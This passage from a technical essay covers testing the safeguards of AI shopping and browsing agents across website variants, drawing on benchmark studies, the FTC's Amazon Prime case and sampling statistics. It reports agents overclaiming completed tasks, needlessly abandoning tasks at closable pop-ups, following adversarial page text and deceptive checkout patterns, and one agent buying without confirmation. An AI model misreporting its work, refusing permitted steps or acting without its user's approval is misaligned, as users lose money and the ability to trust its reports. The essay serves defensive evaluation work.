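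Page changes also led agents to take different steps. Qwen2.5-VL opened an app unrelated to its task in 3% of default runs, but in 40% to 45% of runs when the apps contained long or adversarial text. An agent that opens unrelated apps could reach a payment or deletion by a route that the safeguard's developer never considered.

### Six disturbances on ten websites

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models on ten websites they had built. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B. Each agent attempted the same 149 tasks on clean sites and then under six kinds of disturbance, one at a time. A program checked several points in each task, such as whether the agent had reached the right page or filled in a form correctly. The table gives the average share of these checks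 that the eight models passed.

| Disturbance | What changed | Checks passed | Resemblance to a real A/B variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean site | 54% | – |
| Code noise | Broken-up text and hidden decoy elements | 50% | Partial: redesigns change a page's code, but decoys are more typical of defences against scrapers |
| Failed actions | A 35% chance that a click or text entry did nothing | 46% | Low: this is a fault, not a design |
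| Layout | Resized text, and moved or rotated elements | 46% | High for size and position, low for rotation |
| Pop-ups | Windows that interrupted the task | 43% | High |
| Double-click, with a notice | Some buttons needed two clicks | 31% | Low |
| Double-click, without a notice | The same, but the agent had to work it out | 26% | Low |

The double-click rule lowered the average by far the most, to 26%, but a shop is unlikely to test it on customers. Layout changes and pop-ups, the two most realistic disturbances, lowered the average by about 8 and 11 percentage points. These smaller drops are better guides to what an ordinary experiment might do, though a real experiment usually changes much less than the layout disturbance did. Bai and colleagues call their disturbances controlled abstractions, and they didn't test combinations. Computer science students passed every check under every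 condition.

OpenApps has a similar mixture of ordinary, unusual and hostile page variations. Some, such as dark themes, German text and long descriptions, also appear in real apps. A to-do list in a brush-script font is much less common, and text written to derail an agent is an attack.

StressWeb also compared the tasks agents reported as complete with those they had actually completed. The disturbances made the agents more overconfident, and in the worst case they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. This could undermine a safeguard that relies on the agent's account. Suppose an agent tries to remove a warranty from a basket, the click fails, and the agent believes it worked. It might then ask the user to approve a purchase of "coffee filters only" while the warranty is still in the basket.

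Neither OpenApps nor StressWeb measured how often a safeguard missed an action, and task success is a poor substitute. An agent confused by pop-ups may give up before the payment page, or it may click the wrong button and buy something. Task success falls by the same amount in both cases, but only the second can lose the user money. Both studies do show that changing a page can change what an agent does, which is a reason to measure misses on more than one variant.

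### Added items and inflated totals

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, came closer to measuring misses. They gave five agents 45 shopping tasks that ran through checkout on a working copy of an online shop. During each run, a program added one of seven deceptive patterns to the page. One put an unrequested item, such as a donation, in the basket. Another raised the total by 20%. Others showed pop-ups or banners, or changed the destination of the link the agent needed next.

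The researchers wrote two versions of the agents' safety instructions. A short warning told the agent only that websites might not be trustworthy. The detailed rules told it to check the items and the total before paying, and to stop if anything was wrong. Among runs that reached the altered page, the next table shows how often the agents acted unsafely, for example by clicking the pop-up or going ahead with the altered purchase. The figure before each arrow is for the short warning, and the one after it is for the detailed rules.

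| Model | Promotional pop-up | Added item | Total raised by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% → 6% | 100% → 14% | 100% → 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 11% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% → 41% | 100% → 27% | 100% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% → 21% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% → 34% | 100% → 26% | 100% → 83% |

With only the warning, every agent accepted the added item and the inflated total every time. The detailed rules prevented most mistakes with added items but few with the total. GPT-5.1 noticed the inflated total more often when it was larger, at 1.5 or 2 times the correct amount. Agents followed the altered link in almost every run, even with the detailed rules.

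These results show how much a safeguard's performance can depend on the page. GPT-5.1 with the detailed rules would look excellent to a tester who used only pop-ups, and useless to one who used only inflated totals. Some of the figures for Gemini and Qwen are less certain, because those agents seldom reached the checkout.

The rules also caused needless stops. GPT-4o often gave up when it saw a pop-up that it could have closed. It clicked on far fewer pop-ups than before, but it completed only 16% of those tasks, compared with 13% under the short warning. The study doesn't measure how often the rules cause needless stops on ordinary pages, because every run contained a deceptive pattern.

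The safeguard was only a set of instructions to the agent, and a separate check might have done better. Most A/B tests also don't involve deception, so an average shop's variants should be easier to handle than these. But a legitimate experiment can produce similar pages. A shop might test whether customers buy more when a donation is preselected, or when it leaves the service fee off the itemised list until the last page.

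### Amazon Prime's sign-up and cancellation pages

A US legal case about Amazon's Prime subscription provides some evidence that design tests can affect people too. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Amazon customers moved through the checkout by clicking a large orange "Continue" button, usually at the lower right of the page. Customers without Prime could then reach a page where another orange button towards the bottom right enrolled them in Prime, while a much less noticeable link let them decline. The button's label didn't mention a subscription in either May 2018, when it read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", or February 2020, when it read "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery".

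An agent that had learned to click the orange button to continue could easily have joined Prime. A tester whose account already had Prime would not have seen the page.

The FTC alleged that Amazon regularly tested new designs for these pages. Amazon's designers used the word "clarity" for changes that would stop people from enrolling by accident, and its leaders knew these changes reduced subscriptions. In December 2020, executives decided to reverse some of them. According to one internal memo, clearer designs would bring membership closer to "intentional and genuine members".

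This strongly suggests that the page's design affected how many people enrolled without meaning to. But the section on test results is redacted in the public version of the complaint, so readers can't tell from it how large the effect was. A fall in total subscriptions could also be partly due to people who meant to join but changed their minds after reading the terms.

The court didn't settle the question either. In September 2025, the judge ruled that the federal law on online subscriptions applied to Prime (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Gets Partial Victory in Prime Cancellation Process Suit*, 2025). The judge also found that Amazon had broken this law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms (quoted in Morton, *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*, 2025). Amazon denied wrongdoing.

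The company agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement about a week later, before a trial could test most of the other claims. The FTC said $1.5 billion of this would go to an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. That estimate combines the two problems and doesn't compare page designs.

According to the complaint, Prime members used to need at least six clicks to cancel on a computer and at least eight on a phone. On the computer version, two of the clicks were on buttons labelled "Continue to Cancel", which only opened another page. The last page had five options, and only "End Now" cancelled the membership immediately. "End on [date]" turned off renewal and gave no refund.

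A safeguard that stopped at the word "cancel" would have interrupted the user twice for no reason and could then have missed "End Now". Shortly before the FTC sued, Amazon simplified the process for "at least some subscribers". So for a time, two people who asked an agent to cancel Prime may have needed safeguards that stopped at different points.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

A developer could reply that most of this evidence comes from outdated models. A strong model should understand that "Send my filters" places an order. A safeguard that predicts what a click will do should be less sensitive to a change of label than one that looks for particular words.

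Some evidence supports this. GPT-5.1 ignored the pop-ups that GPT-4o clicked in more than half of its runs, and the larger models in OpenApps completed more tasks than the smaller ones. But newer models were not better at everything. GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4o on inflated totals. In StressWeb, pop-ups reduced GPT-5.2's score from 55.5% to 39.8%, while the older o4-mini's score fell less, from 61.4% to 50.3%. In WebGuard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was usually more accurate overall when it could reason at length, but usually recognised fewer HIGH actions.

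All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the studies can't show how well the best current agents would do.

In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards that judge an action by its predicted consequences. Ten open models received a user's goal, a security policy, a page and a proposed action. Each model predicted what the action would do, then chose to execute it, ask the user or block it. People judged 86.1% of 3,000 sampled predictions plausible, but many of the decisions were still wrong.

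A prediction can be accurate and still leave out the fact that matters. For example, a model might correctly predict that a software update will install but leave out that it comes from an unverified source. A shopping agent could likewise predict that "the filters will arrive on Friday" and leave out the monthly subscription.

One 8-billion-parameter model in the study allowed only 0.08% of the unsafe actions, or about two out of 2,400. It also blocked 99.9% of the actions the policy prohibited, but it recognised none of the cases where it should have asked the user. It would therefore be little use as a safeguard for someone who wanted to approve their own purchases. The models in the study were fairly small open ones, and larger models may be better at choosing when to ask.

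Even a perfect judge of pages would leave two problems. Some consequences depend on the user's account and don't appear on the page, as with the administrator's "Remove" button. And good judgement doesn't help if the safeguard never runs. Let $r$ be the share of high-consequence actions needing a stop on which the safeguard runs, and $w$ the share of those that it wrongly allows. The miss rate is then

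$$m = (1 - r) + r w$$

Suppose that in one variant, 20% of purchases go through a payment panel where the safeguard doesn't run, and the safeguard misses 10% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1$, or 28%. A model ten times better at judging pages would miss 1% of the purchases it checked, but the overall miss rate would still be about 21%. The developer could lower the miss rate much more by running the safeguard on every action, as Anthropic does in its browser agent.

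A developer could test whether stronger models reduce the effect of variants by running an old and a new model on the same tasks, with the same safeguard, and comparing their miss rates on each variant. The average alone could be misleading, as in these invented results.

| | Miss rate on variant A | Miss rate on variant B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 40% | 25% | 30 points |
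| New model, first possible result | 1% | 4% | 2.5% | 3 points |
| New model, second possible result | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40 points |

The average would improve if the new model missed 1% on one variant and 4% on the other, or if it missed 0% and 40%. But the choice of variant would matter much less than before in the first case and more in the second. The developer would have to repeat each run enough times to tell a real gap from chance. WebGuard, OpenApps and StressWeb don't report results this way, and the tests of deceptive pages compare different tricks instead of ordinary variants of one checkout. The comparison would also need the false stop rate on each variant, because a safeguard that blocked every click would also close the gap.

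## What a test on one variant can and cannot establish

A safeguard can have a different miss rate on each variant of a page, so a test on one variant measures only part of the risk users face. The size of that part depends on the share of users' payments, deletions and other high-consequence actions that happen on that variant.

### The overall miss rate

Let $w_v$ be the share of all high-consequence actions needing a stop that happen on variant $v$, and let $p_v$ be the safeguard's miss rate there. The overall miss rate $P$ is

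$$P = \sum_v w_v\, p_v$$

A test on variant 1 estimates $p_1$, and so only the first term of this sum.

Engineers judge industrial safety equipment in a similar way. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a measure from the international standard IEC 61508, the probability that a safety system can't do its job when it is needed. Each occasion when it is needed is called a "demand". In the simplest case, an engineer lists the possible demands, estimates how often each occurs, and adds up the probabilities of those on which the system fails.

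A demand on a safeguard is an action before which the agent should stop, so each variant should be weighted by its share of those actions, not its share of page views. These shares can differ widely. Suppose agents visit the coffee-filter shop 10,000 times in a week. The shop shows a checkout with a review page in 9,000 visits and a one-click checkout, for customers with saved cards, in the other 1,000. Those returning customers order much more often, so each variant produces 90 purchases that need approval. If the safeguard misses 2% of purchases on the review-page variant and 20% on the one-click variant, weighting by page views gives an overall miss rate of 3.8%, but the true rate is 11% because each variant accounts for half of the purchases.

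The weights also depend on the agent. An agent that struggles to complete a variant's payment form will attempt few payments there, so the variant's share of sales to human customers may be a poor guide to its share of the agent's payment attempts.

A site usually keeps a visitor on the same variant, so the miss rate an individual user faces may differ from the overall rate. A customer with the one-click checkout, for example, faces a miss rate of 20%, not the overall 11%. More generally, Zhao points out that two people can run an identical program and have very different chances of seeing it fail.

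### A clean test on a site with hidden misses

Suppose one variant accounts for 5% of the relevant actions, and the safeguard misses 40% of those actions and none on any other variant. The overall miss rate is then $0.05 \times 0.40$, or 2%.

A developer tests 300 purchases on one of the good variants and finds no misses. This doesn't prove that the miss rate there is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If the rate were $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper 95% bound:

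$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 300 trials the bound is about 1%. Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests for harmful answers from AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A tester needs 299 clean trials to have less than a 5% chance of passing a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time.

The developer's bound is correct for the variant tested, but the site's true miss rate is twice as high. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate for a different set, unless the tester has reason to connect the two sets.

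If each variant's share of the relevant actions is known, a test on one variant can set a loose upper bound on the safeguard's miss rate for the whole site. If the tested variant accounts for 60% of those actions, the safeguard could at worst miss all of the other 40%, so the bound is about 41%. If the tested variant accounts for 95%, the bound is about 6%. A test on one variant can therefore be quite informative about a site where nearly everyone gets the same page.

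The developer would have done much better with 300 purchases drawn at random from all users' purchases. Such a sample would contain six misses on average and have only a 0.2% chance of containing none.

A tester needs 59 independent random draws to have a 95% chance of reaching the bad variant at least once, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. But the safeguard works 60% of the time even on that variant, so the tester could reach it and still see no miss. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the tester needs 149 draws, with one run on each.

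*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two smartphone agents, both running on GPT-5.5, on the same 35 tasks with and without disturbances such as incoming calls, rotated screens and overlays. Without the disturbances, neither agent did anything unsafe. If the 35 tasks count as independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on each agent's rate of unsafe behavior is 8.2%. With the disturbances, one agent acted unsafely in 20% of runs and the other in 46%.

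These figures don't carry over to a shop's A/B test, because an incoming call is not a page variant and neither agent had a separate safeguard. But nobody could have predicted either figure from the clean result.

### What 1,000 trials on one variant are worth

Now suppose that a tester draws $k$ variants at random, each with a probability equal to its share $w_v$, and runs $n$ trials on each. The average of all the results is an estimate of $P$, with two sources of error. The tester may happen to draw unusually easy or hard variants, and the safeguard's results also vary between runs on the same variant. Call the first variance $\sigma_b^2$ (between variants) and the second $\sigma_w^2$ (within a variant). Averaging over $k$ variants divides the first by $k$, and averaging over all the trials divides the second by $kn$:

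$$\text{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{kn}$$

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for tasks instead of variants. More runs per variant reduce only the second term, so a fixed total number of trials is best divided among as many variants as possible, with few runs on each.

Let $\rho$ be the share of the total variance that comes from differences between variants, $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$. This is also the correlation between two results on the same variant. Because each result is either a miss or a correct stop, the total variance is $P(1-P)$, and the formula becomes

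$$\text{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{P(1-P)}{kn}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction is the variance that $kn$ independent trials would have. The part in brackets is the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, traces to surveys that interviewed clusters of people from the same neighbourhoods. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

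The next table compares four ways to spend 1,000 trials if $\rho$ is 0.05 and the overall miss rate is 10%.

| Variants × trials on each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 50.95 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 10 × 100 | 5.95 | 168 | 2.3 points |
| 50 × 20 | 1.95 | 513 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

With one variant, even a million trials would be worth no more than 20 independent ones ($1/\rho$).

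The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, roughly what a tester would find if the safeguard missed 3% of actions on half the variants and 17% on the other half. In the hidden-failure example, where the safeguard works perfectly on almost all the variants and fails badly on one, $\rho$ is about 0.39. The developer's 300 clean purchases on one variant therefore gave less information than three independent purchases would have.

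Researchers have measured $\rho$ for other kinds of groups. Mustahsan and colleagues found values from 0.30 to 0.77 for AI agents' repeated attempts at the same task. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), the correlation between language models' responses to the same prompt was 0.26, which made 2,400 responses worth only 407 independent ones. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, reports values from almost zero to 0.31, and its results varied more between repeated runs than between scenarios. Two versions of one checkout are probably more alike than two unrelated tasks, so $\rho$ could well be lower for page variants. But a safeguard that relies on a review page could work perfectly on one version and fail completely on the next, which would make $\rho$ high.

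A common mistake is to leave out the design effect and count every run as independent. *GYROval* (2026) calls this error by its statistical name, pseudoreplication. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, checked three popular language model tests in which questions came in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. The correct standard errors were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as those calculated without accounting for the groups.

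The formula also assumes that the tester draws variants at random in proportion to their shares, and that runs on the same variant are independent of one another apart from sharing that variant. If the tester uses whichever variant loads first, the formula can't account for the resulting bias. If a site has only four variants and the tester covers all of them and knows their shares, choosing variants adds no error, and only the variation between runs remains.

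A tester who has seen only one variant can't estimate $\rho$, because that requires comparing variants. Anglin's correction for small numbers of groups uses the number of groups minus one, which is zero here, so it gives no interval. *GYROval* mentions a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which standard methods tend to underestimate the error. Kaur warns against putting the reduced number of trials into the exact formula for a confidence bound, because the design effect is only an approximation. A tester with 1,000 clean trials on one variant therefore shouldn't report the bound for 20 clean trials (14%) as the site's upper limit.

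### Why repeated runs can agree and still mislead

Suppose a developer repeats a test of 1,000 purchases three times on the same variant and measures miss rates of 2.1%, 1.9% and 2.0%. This agreement is good evidence that the miss rate on that variant is about 2%. But the results would agree just as well if the safeguard missed 40% of purchases on another variant. The three tests measure the variation between runs, $\sigma_w^2$, and provide no information about the variation between variants, $\sigma_b^2$.

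The two kinds of variation can differ in practice, as Ullrich and colleagues found when they changed the design of their apps.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency on its own. They repeat a task and calculate $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A safeguard that always stops at the review page and always misses the one-click purchase would get a perfect consistency score on both pages.

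Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to a changed environment by dividing the agent's accuracy after the change by its accuracy before. This comes closer to a test of variants, although the changes they describe are to things like date formats and the order of data fields. An average can still hide a bad variant. In the hidden-failure example, the safeguard would stop correctly 100% of the time on the original page and 98% of the time across the site, for a robustness score of 0.98. Similarly, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

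### Low on average, low in every group, or no misses

A developer who says that a safeguard works on a site could mean several things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | True in the hidden-failure example? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average miss rate is below 5% | Yes, it is 2% | A random sample of relevant actions across the site, or results weighted to match one |
| The miss rate is below 5% in every named group, such as phone users | Only if no group gets the bad variant too often | A large enough random sample within each group |
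| The safeguard never misses on any variant | No | A protection that doesn't depend on the page |

When a test is meant to estimate the average miss rate, each test case should be as likely to appear in the test as in real use, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). A tester who already has results in the wrong proportions can reweight them, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes for AI systems. For example, suppose 100 trials on the bad variant produce 40 misses and 100 trials spread over the good variants produce none. The raw miss rate is 20%, but weighting the two results by their shares of real use, 5% and 95%, gives the correct 2%. Reweighting can't help with a variant the tester never reached, because there is no result to reweight.

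Each variant's share of relevant actions may also be uncertain, so *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates a range of possible shares from usage logs. If the bad variant could account for 3% to 10% of relevant actions, the overall miss rate could be 1.2% to 4%.

A claim about every group needs more trials. Fifty-nine independent trials without a miss put the upper bound on one group's miss rate just below 5%, so ten groups need 590. But each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong could be much higher. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds, the tester needs 104 trials without a miss in each group, or 1,040 in total.

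Even then, a bad variant could go unnoticed. If the shop assigns it at random, it will account for about 5% of relevant actions among phone users, laptop users and Germans alike. Each group will have a miss rate of about 2% and meet the 5% standard, even though customers on the bad variant face a miss rate of 40%.

No amount of sampling can show that a safeguard never misses. Each clean trial lowers the upper bound on the miss rate, but never to zero. Testing every variant once wouldn't be enough either, because an agent can act differently on the next run. But a single miss disproves the claim. Rabanser and colleagues mention one from real use, in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

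A protection that works the same way whatever the page looks like would better support such a claim. For instance, a bank could decline every charge to a card until the user approves it in the bank's own app. That would cover payments with that card, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting files.

### Comparing two safeguards on one variant

A developer might object that they often need to know only which of two safeguards is better, not the site's overall miss rate. Testing both on the same page may be enough for that, the developer could argue, because an unusually easy page is easy for both.

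This argument is reasonable and has statistical support. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. For example, if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference, according to Miller's formula. *Who Gets Named* also treats shared prompts as an advantage when comparing models, although they are a drawback when estimating an overall rate.

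A test on one variant can favour the wrong safeguard if the safeguards rank differently on another variant. Suppose safeguard A misses 1% of purchases on the review-page variant and 30% on the one-click variant, while safeguard B misses 3% and 5%. A test on the review-page variant alone would favour A. But if 20% of purchases are one-click, A misses 6.8% of all purchases and B misses 3.4%. A is the better choice only if less than about 7% of purchases are one-click.

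The evidence on how often rankings change is mixed, and it covers how well agents complete tasks, not how well safeguards stop them. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), models' scores varied across test environments, but their ranking stayed the same.

Bai and colleagues found that some changes to a website reversed which model scored higher. On their clean websites, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 57.5% of checks and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 55.0%. With pop-ups added, Sonnet still led by 45.2% to 42.3%. When some buttons needed a double click and the page explained this, Opus led by 39.0% to 31.6%. Averaged over all seven conditions, the two models were nearly equal. Sonnet's small lead on the clean sites could be due to chance, and real shops seldom require double clicks, so this is weak evidence that ordinary A/B tests would change a ranking.

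An easy variant can also hide differences between agents. The two smartphone agents that Wu and colleagues tested had identical scores for safety and task completion on undisturbed screens, so those results gave a developer no reason to choose one over the other. Once the disturbances began, one agent acted unsafely more than twice as often as the other.

Testing on one variant is probably most useful for checking whether an update has made a safeguard worse. Zhao distinguishes between testing to find faults and testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use. If the updated safeguard misses something it used to catch on that variant's page, the failure is worth investigating even if the page is rare. But an improvement on that page may come from a fix that helps nowhere else, such as adding the exact words on its order button to a list. Running the old and new versions on a second,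 very different variant would be an easy way to check for this.

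## How to choose which variants to test

A tester outside a company can't get a list of its website's variants and pick from it. The tester can choose only the conditions that produce variants, such as the account, device, country and cookie, and see which pages come back. The work has seven steps:

1. Define the users and the actions that need a stop.
2. List the factors that could change the safeguard's decision.
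3. Build a sampling frame, a list of the profiles and vantage points to draw from.
4. Draw the sample.
5. Record each page.
6. Group the pages by differences that matter to the safeguard.
7. Estimate the miss rate and the share of sessions that would meet an unseen variant, and report both.

### From users to a sampling frame

For an agent that books hotels on a travel site and should ask its user before booking, the relevant users are the people who book through it, who may differ a lot from the site's other customers. The developer also has to decide which actions the agent must ask about. It might need to ask about a room with free cancellation only if the room costs more than $200, but it always needs to ask about a non-refundable one. It might also need to ask about travel insurance that the site adds at the last step.

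A factor is worth testing if the developer can describe how it might change the safeguard's decision. For example, a saved card can remove the payment page, a phone's small screen can leave the total out of view, and the visitor's country can change the button's wording. The size of the hotel photos probably doesn't need testing.

The sampling frame then combines these factors into profiles, for example "laptop, saved card, US home connection", and lists each profile's share of the agent's bookings, which the developer can get from the product's logs. The frame doesn't need to list the site's hidden experiments, because the site also randomly assigns each new cookie or account to an experiment bucket.

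A condition missing from the frame cannot be sampled, and no later calculation can make up for its absence. For instance, if the logs come from an American trial of the agent, they contain no German checkouts. The frame can also favour pages that are easy to test. Sakib and colleagues chose the sites for some of their smaller experiments from 450 on which one of their agents had already loaded a page and recorded tracking. This was practical for a study of tracking, but a safeguard tester who did the same would leave out the sites that block agents.

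### Fresh, persistent and real profiles

| Profile | What it can reach | What it misses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, with no cookies or history | Variants for new visitors, with a new bucket each time | Saved cards, past orders, older experiments | Looks like a first-time visitor, or a machine |
| Persistent test account | Some variants for returning customers | Years of real use | Each run can change the account |
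| A consenting user's own profile | Pages that depend on real history | People who don't volunteer | A mistake affects a real person |

Studies that recruit real people don't always use their real browser profiles. The 26 people in the study by Sakib and colleagues browsed in a separate profile with its data cleared, so their behaviour was human but their usual cookies were missing. The 300 volunteers recruited by Hannak and colleagues kept their cookies. Whenever a volunteer ran a search, the researchers' computer sent the same search twice more from browsers without cookies. The researchers compared these two extra searches with each other to measure noise.

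A safeguard tester could use this design without running an agent on anyone's account. Volunteers could open the checkout, stop before booking and send the tester a copy of the page, as Instacart's shoppers did with their baskets. The tester would learn which variants real customers get and could then look for a test account that gets the same ones. The pages would show whether a saved card removes a step, but not what the agent would do there.

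### Four ways to draw a sample

| What the tester wants to know | How to draw | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rate across all bookings | At random, in proportion to real use | Rare conditions seldom turn up |
| The miss rate for a named group | A separate random sample within each group | Every group needs enough runs |
| The effect of a rare, dangerous condition | More often than it occurs, followed by reweighting | The tester must know how often it really occurs |
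| Whether any variant defeats the safeguard | Deliberate search | Gives no rate |

Statisticians call the named groups strata. If the tester cares only about the overall rate, the best number of runs for each stratum depends on its size and on how much its results vary. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the standard rule, called Neyman allocation:

$$n_h \propto N_h S_h$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of runs in stratum $h$, $N_h$ is the size of the stratum, and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of its results. If the safeguard's miss rate in the stratum is $p_h$, then $S_h$ is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. A stratum in which the safeguard misses 20% of bookings therefore needs about twice as many runs as an equally large stratum in which it misses 4%.

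Using strata may improve precision only modestly. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared ways of dividing test questions among strata. Equal and proportional splits both had about 91% of the mean squared error of simple random sampling, and a version of Neyman allocation had about 84%. A better reason to use strata is that they give a separate result for each named group.

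Oversampling helps when a dangerous condition is rare. Suppose 2% of the agent's bookings go through a one-click checkout. A random sample of 500 bookings would contain about ten of them, too few to measure the miss rate there. The tester instead makes one-click bookings 20% of the sample and gives each result the weight $P/Q$, its share in real use divided by its share in the test:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, m_i$$

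In this formula, $m_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct stop. A one-click result gets a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, and any other result gets 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. If the safeguard misses 30 of the 100 one-click bookings and 4 of the other 400, the raw miss rate is 6.8%, but the weighted rate is 1.6%.

Engineers use the same method, called importance sampling, to estimate rare failures in machines such as self-driving cars and aircraft. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that it can give an unbiased failure rate with fewer tests. But the estimate can be badly wrong when the test sample covers real use poorly. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the weights can then become very uneven, so a few results dominate it.

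A simple precaution is to keep drawing part of the sample from ordinary use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses this to cap the weights. If half of the draws follow ordinary use and the tester chooses the other half freely, no result can have a weight above 2.

In a deliberate search for failures, the tester tries a page, sees how the safeguard reacts, and changes the next page to make a miss more likely. This can find failures that a random sample of any practical size would not include. But the share of attempts that succeed depends on the tester's skill and persistence. Suppose one tester gets the safeguard to miss on 9 of 60 pages and a more experienced tester on 30 of 60. Users face the same risk in both cases, so neither 15% nor 50% is an estimate of that risk. *CART* (2026), which describes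 an automated search for failures in language models, likewise warns that the share of its tests spent on a category is not an estimate of how common that category is in real use.

A search that finds nothing doesn't establish a low rate either, because testers with limited access or resources often overlook faults, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. If the search does find a failure, the tester can estimate its rate by checking how often its trigger appears in the random sample. For example, if the safeguard always misses a button labelled "Hold my room", and that button appears in 3 of 200 sampled sessions, the failure affects roughly 1.5% of sessions.

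### Seven tests for every pair of settings

Fifteen factors with two options each have $2^{15}$, or 32,768, combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of a few factors at a time instead of all of them at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of software that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. Ten tests are enough to cover every pair of components of different types, such as each browser with each operating system.

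For fifteen two-option factors, seven tests are enough. The exact rule is in Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*. The smallest number of tests that covers every pair of settings among $k$ factors is the smallest $n$ for which

$$\binom{n-1}{\lceil n/2\rceil} \ge k$$

The left side is $\binom{6}{4} = 15$ when $n=7$, but only 10 when $n=6$. To build the seven tests, the tester switches every factor off in the first test, then switches each factor on in four of the other six, using a different set of four for each factor. There are 15 such sets. Any two sets overlap, so any two factors are both on in some test. Neither set contains the other, so each factor is also on without the other in some test. Both factors are off in the first test.

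The same construction for four factors gives five tests:

| Test | Saved card | Phone | German site | Insurance preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every pair of settings appears in this table, but no test combines a saved card, a laptop and the American site. That combination could easily be the most common one among the agent's customers. If the site offers one-click booking only to those customers, the safeguard can miss every booking they make even when all five tests pass. Seven tests for fifteen factors have the same weakness, because any three two-option factors have eight combinations and seven tests must leave out at least one.

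Some failures occur only when several settings combine. NIST reports that in a NASA database application, a single setting triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two settings accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%. Across all the software it studied, no failure required more than six. But NIST warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% or more of the faults in a system. These figures describe ordinary software, and an AI safeguard's mistakes may follow a different pattern. Covering every combination of three settings takes more tests, but the number is often manageable. Twelve settings with two options each require 15 tests, according to Lawrence and colleagues.

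Each test also needs several runs. If the safeguard misses 40% of bookings under some pair of settings, a single run has a 60% chance of passing. With six runs, the chance that all of them pass is about 5%.

The site's own engineers can switch its flags on and off to create these combinations. An outside tester can choose the country, device and login, but usually has to leave the hidden flags to chance. This works fairly well if the flags are independent and each is on for half of visitors. Fifteen such flags have 420 pairs of settings, and twenty fresh profiles would miss only about one of them on average. But twenty profiles would probably miss a staged rollout that reaches only 1% of visitors.

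After sampling, the tester can check which combinations of settings the sample included. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate this coverage for any set of tests, however chosen. On a website, the calculation works only for settings that leave a visible trace, such as a button label or an experiment's name in the page's code.

### Separating country and login from chance

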